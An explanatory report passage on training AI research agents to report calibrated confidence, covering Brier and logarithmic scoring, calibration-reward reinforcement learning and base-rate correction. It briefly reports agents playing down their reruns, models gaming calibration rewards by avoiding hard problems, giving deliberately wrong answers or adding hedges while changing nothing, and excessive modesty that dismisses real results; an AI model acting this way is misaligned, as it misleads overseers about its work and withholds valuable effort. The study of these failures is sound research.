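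A threshold teaches a model when to speak but not what number to give. For that, a trainer can use a proper scoring rule, a reward for probability statements that is highest, on average, when the speaker states its true belief. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For claims that are true 10% of the time, the average penalty is

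- stating 90%: 0.1 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.73
- stating 10%: 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

In general, if a claim is true with probability *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The number the model states doesn't affect the first part, and the second is zero only when that number is *p*. In the software experiment, a model that gave every report 55% would have an average penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.15 for one that used the search history correctly.

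The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The table uses claims that are true 10% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which is a problem in well-searched fields, where a new claim is unlikely to be right. Suppose a claim has a 0.2% chance of being right and the model says 2%. This tenfold error raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0003, while it raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.014. Training on the Brier score would therefore do little to teach a model to account for whether ten people or a thousand had looked.

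For ranges, Weston and colleagues use a proper score in which lower is better. It adds the width of the range to 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, both on a logarithmic scale. If the true value is 0.70, the range 0.68–0.72 scores 0.025, the vague range 0.35–1.40 scores 0.60, and the confident but wrong range 1.15–1.25 scores 8.66.

### Training with calibration rewards

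As *DualStake* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for being right. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. A program checks the answer, and the reward is

1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 80% confidence scores 0.96, a wrong one at 80% scores −0.64, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

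The logarithmic score would not be safe here. A model that was 50% sure of its answer would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could raise its score to zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues, who introduced RLCR in 2025, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, some of which were missing. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the calibration error, the average gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR, with nearly the same accuracy. On unfamiliar sets of questions, the errors were 0.46 and 0.21. The improvement is large, but a model whose confidence is off by an average of 21 points is still a poor guide to whether a discovery is real.

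Rewarding Doubt, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, treats the answer as fixed and trains only the confidence the model states afterward. It uses the logarithmic score, and because the answer is fixed, the model can't give a deliberately wrong one to improve its score. They trained on trivia questions and found that the improvement carried over to kinds of questions not used in training.

Both methods used questions with known answers. *DualStake* extends the approach to agents that search the web over many steps, and trains two confidence estimates, one for the agent's evidence and one for its answer. A discovery agent would need a third estimate, of how likely the claim was before the evidence, given who had already searched.

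When a question has no known answer yet, a trainer can wait for the outcome and use it to score the model's prediction. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues gave a model with 14 billion parameters questions from a prediction market and news headlines from before the outcome. The model stated a probability, and its reward depended on what then happened. The trained model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. The test questions were about later events but came from the same kind of market, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to theorems or bug reports.

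The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that models can learn to decline when their evidence is weak, but cites work suggesting that this ability may not transfer to cases where uncertainty is greatest. A surprising claim about a famous problem is one of those cases.

### Keeping a record instead of retraining

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, try to match claims to evidence without changing the model. Their system, StatefulDiscovery, makes an agent keep written records as it explores a dataset. For each pattern it notices, the agent writes down a main hypothesis, some alternatives, and some checks for errors in the data. Before each analysis, it writes down the result it expects. Afterward, it marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or undecided, and chooses whether to dig deeper, move on or stop.

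In one example, dyslexic readers seemed to lose more accuracy than other readers when they read fast. The effect was statistically significant and the choice of page did not explain it, but it was unstable when the agent resampled the data. The claim was marked in the record as partly supported, so the final report stated it cautiously.

A language model acting as judge preferred StatefulDiscovery's claims to those of the closest competing system on 31 of 40 datasets. "Calibrated" here means that the wording of a claim fits the evidence, and the agents gave no probabilities to score. They also had no web access, so they couldn't have known what others had tried. But writing down the expected result first is a sensible response to the failure in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, where agents couldn't work out what each hypothesis predicted. An agent's owner could also keep a record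 of earlier searches by others and of every analysis the agent has run.

### What a model could practice on

Researchers have already built much of the material for training this skill, but mostly as tests.

| Material | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Literature up to a date, with later outcomes | *IdeaTaste* as a test; training on market questions | Training on which claimed discoveries held up |
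| Old and new code, with and without flaws | Tests that measure how many known flaws a model finds | Training confidence to follow search effort |
| Tasks with nothing to find | Controls in the tests by Huang and colleagues and by Weston and colleagues | Making them common in training |
| Experts' verdicts on real work | Tests built from reviews and corrections | Training on maintainers' verdicts on bug reports |
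| A required estimate of who has looked and how often the agent tried | – | All of it |

If trainers plant a flaw in twenty-year-old code, that flaw has not survived twenty years of auditing, so a model trained on many such examples would learn that old code is as full of flaws as new code. It would be better to use the code as it stood in, say, 2020, and label it with the flaws people have found since. Even then, some labels will be wrong. A trainer in 2020 would have marked a correct report of the old OpenBSD flaw as false, because nobody knew about the flaw until 2026.

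The share of tasks with nothing to find also matters, because the model will learn it as a base rate. If that share differs from the one the model meets later, the owner can correct its odds by multiplying them by

prior odds in use / prior odds in training

Suppose a model trained on code where one function in ten had a flaw gives a report a 69% chance of being correct. In the old program, where one function in 200 has a flaw, we multiply the odds by (1/199) / (1/9), or about 0.045, which lowers the probability to 9%.

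Expert verdicts are plentiful but noisy. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' soundness scores. *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 248 cases built from six months of senior researchers correcting their agents' scientific judgment. Curl's verdicts on bug reports suit this purpose better because they come with a long record of earlier searching. But curl rejects some real bugs that another project would accept, so the model would also need to see each project's rules.

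In the required estimate, the agent would state who had probably examined the question and with what tools, and how many attempts it had made itself. Software should supply the count of attempts from the log, since both agents in Epoch AI's test played down their reruns. Trainers can rarely check the agent's estimate of who else has searched, but they could score it in simulated fields where they ran the searches themselves.

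### Could a model become too modest?

A model that can choose its own problems can easily earn calibration rewards by choosing easy ones. Under RLCR, an honest attempt at a famous problem with a 5% chance of success earns an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, while one at a routine problem with a 90% chance earns 0.81. Training could therefore steer the model away from the problems where a discovery would be most valuable.

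The proposed remedy is to separate the decision to search from the confidence reported afterward. Suppose a solution is worth $10,000, an attempt costs $50 including checks, and the agent has a 5% chance of finding a correct proof and a 19% chance of producing a convincing wrong one. The attempt is worth about $500 on average, so the owner should make it. If the agent then announces a proof, its confidence before any checking should be 5 / (5 + 19), or 21%. Refusing to try because the proof would probably be wrong would be a mistake. During training, the owner could assign the problems and require a probability for every one, including those where the agent found nothing, so that the model can't improve its score by avoiding the hard ones.

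A model might also learn cautious phrases and change nothing else. It might add "may" and "potentially" to every sentence and still report 95%, or call its result a breakthrough in the headline and state a low figure below. DISCERN's agents already mention problems without letting them affect their conclusions. Scoring the stated figure deals with the first case. For the second, a trainer could have someone who sees the text without the figure guess how confident the agent is, and penalize any gap between the guess and the figure.

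The most serious objection is that a trained model may keep a base rate that is too low for later models' discoveries. About 5% of reports to curl described a real vulnerability in 2025, and about 15% did by the following spring. A model trained on the 2025 verdicts would have started 2026 with a base rate only a third as high as it should have been. The change was larger in mathematics, and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed one of OpenAI's October results as a hallucination.

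It would be safer to give the model a current table of such rates with each claim than to train the rates into it. A trainer could vary the numbers in the table from one example to the next, so that the model would learn to calculate from the table instead of memorizing rates that go out of date.

The table still has to be filled in for each new model, which the owner can do by running the model on functions with and without known flaws at each level of search effort, preferably using flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The next table shows how much the result matters for a claim with a prior probability of 1%.

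| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 5% | 2 | 2% |
| New model finds more | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9% |
| New model also errs less | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 50% |

Low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. If the new model raises five false alarms on 1,000 sound functions, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.2%, so the probability in the last row could be between 30% and 76%.

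The owner should also repeat the measurement when the model's settings change. In Weston and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 scored 0.77 at its default setting and 0.028 at a higher reasoning setting, where it was no longer detectably worse than Astra at its default. Rates measured at one setting would have been badly wrong for the other.

As other people start to use a new model, they also add to the history of searching. Once thousands of them have run it on the same code, its reports on that code have a lower prior, although it finds as much as before on a fresh test. The owner therefore has to update the count of earlier searches even when the model stays the same.
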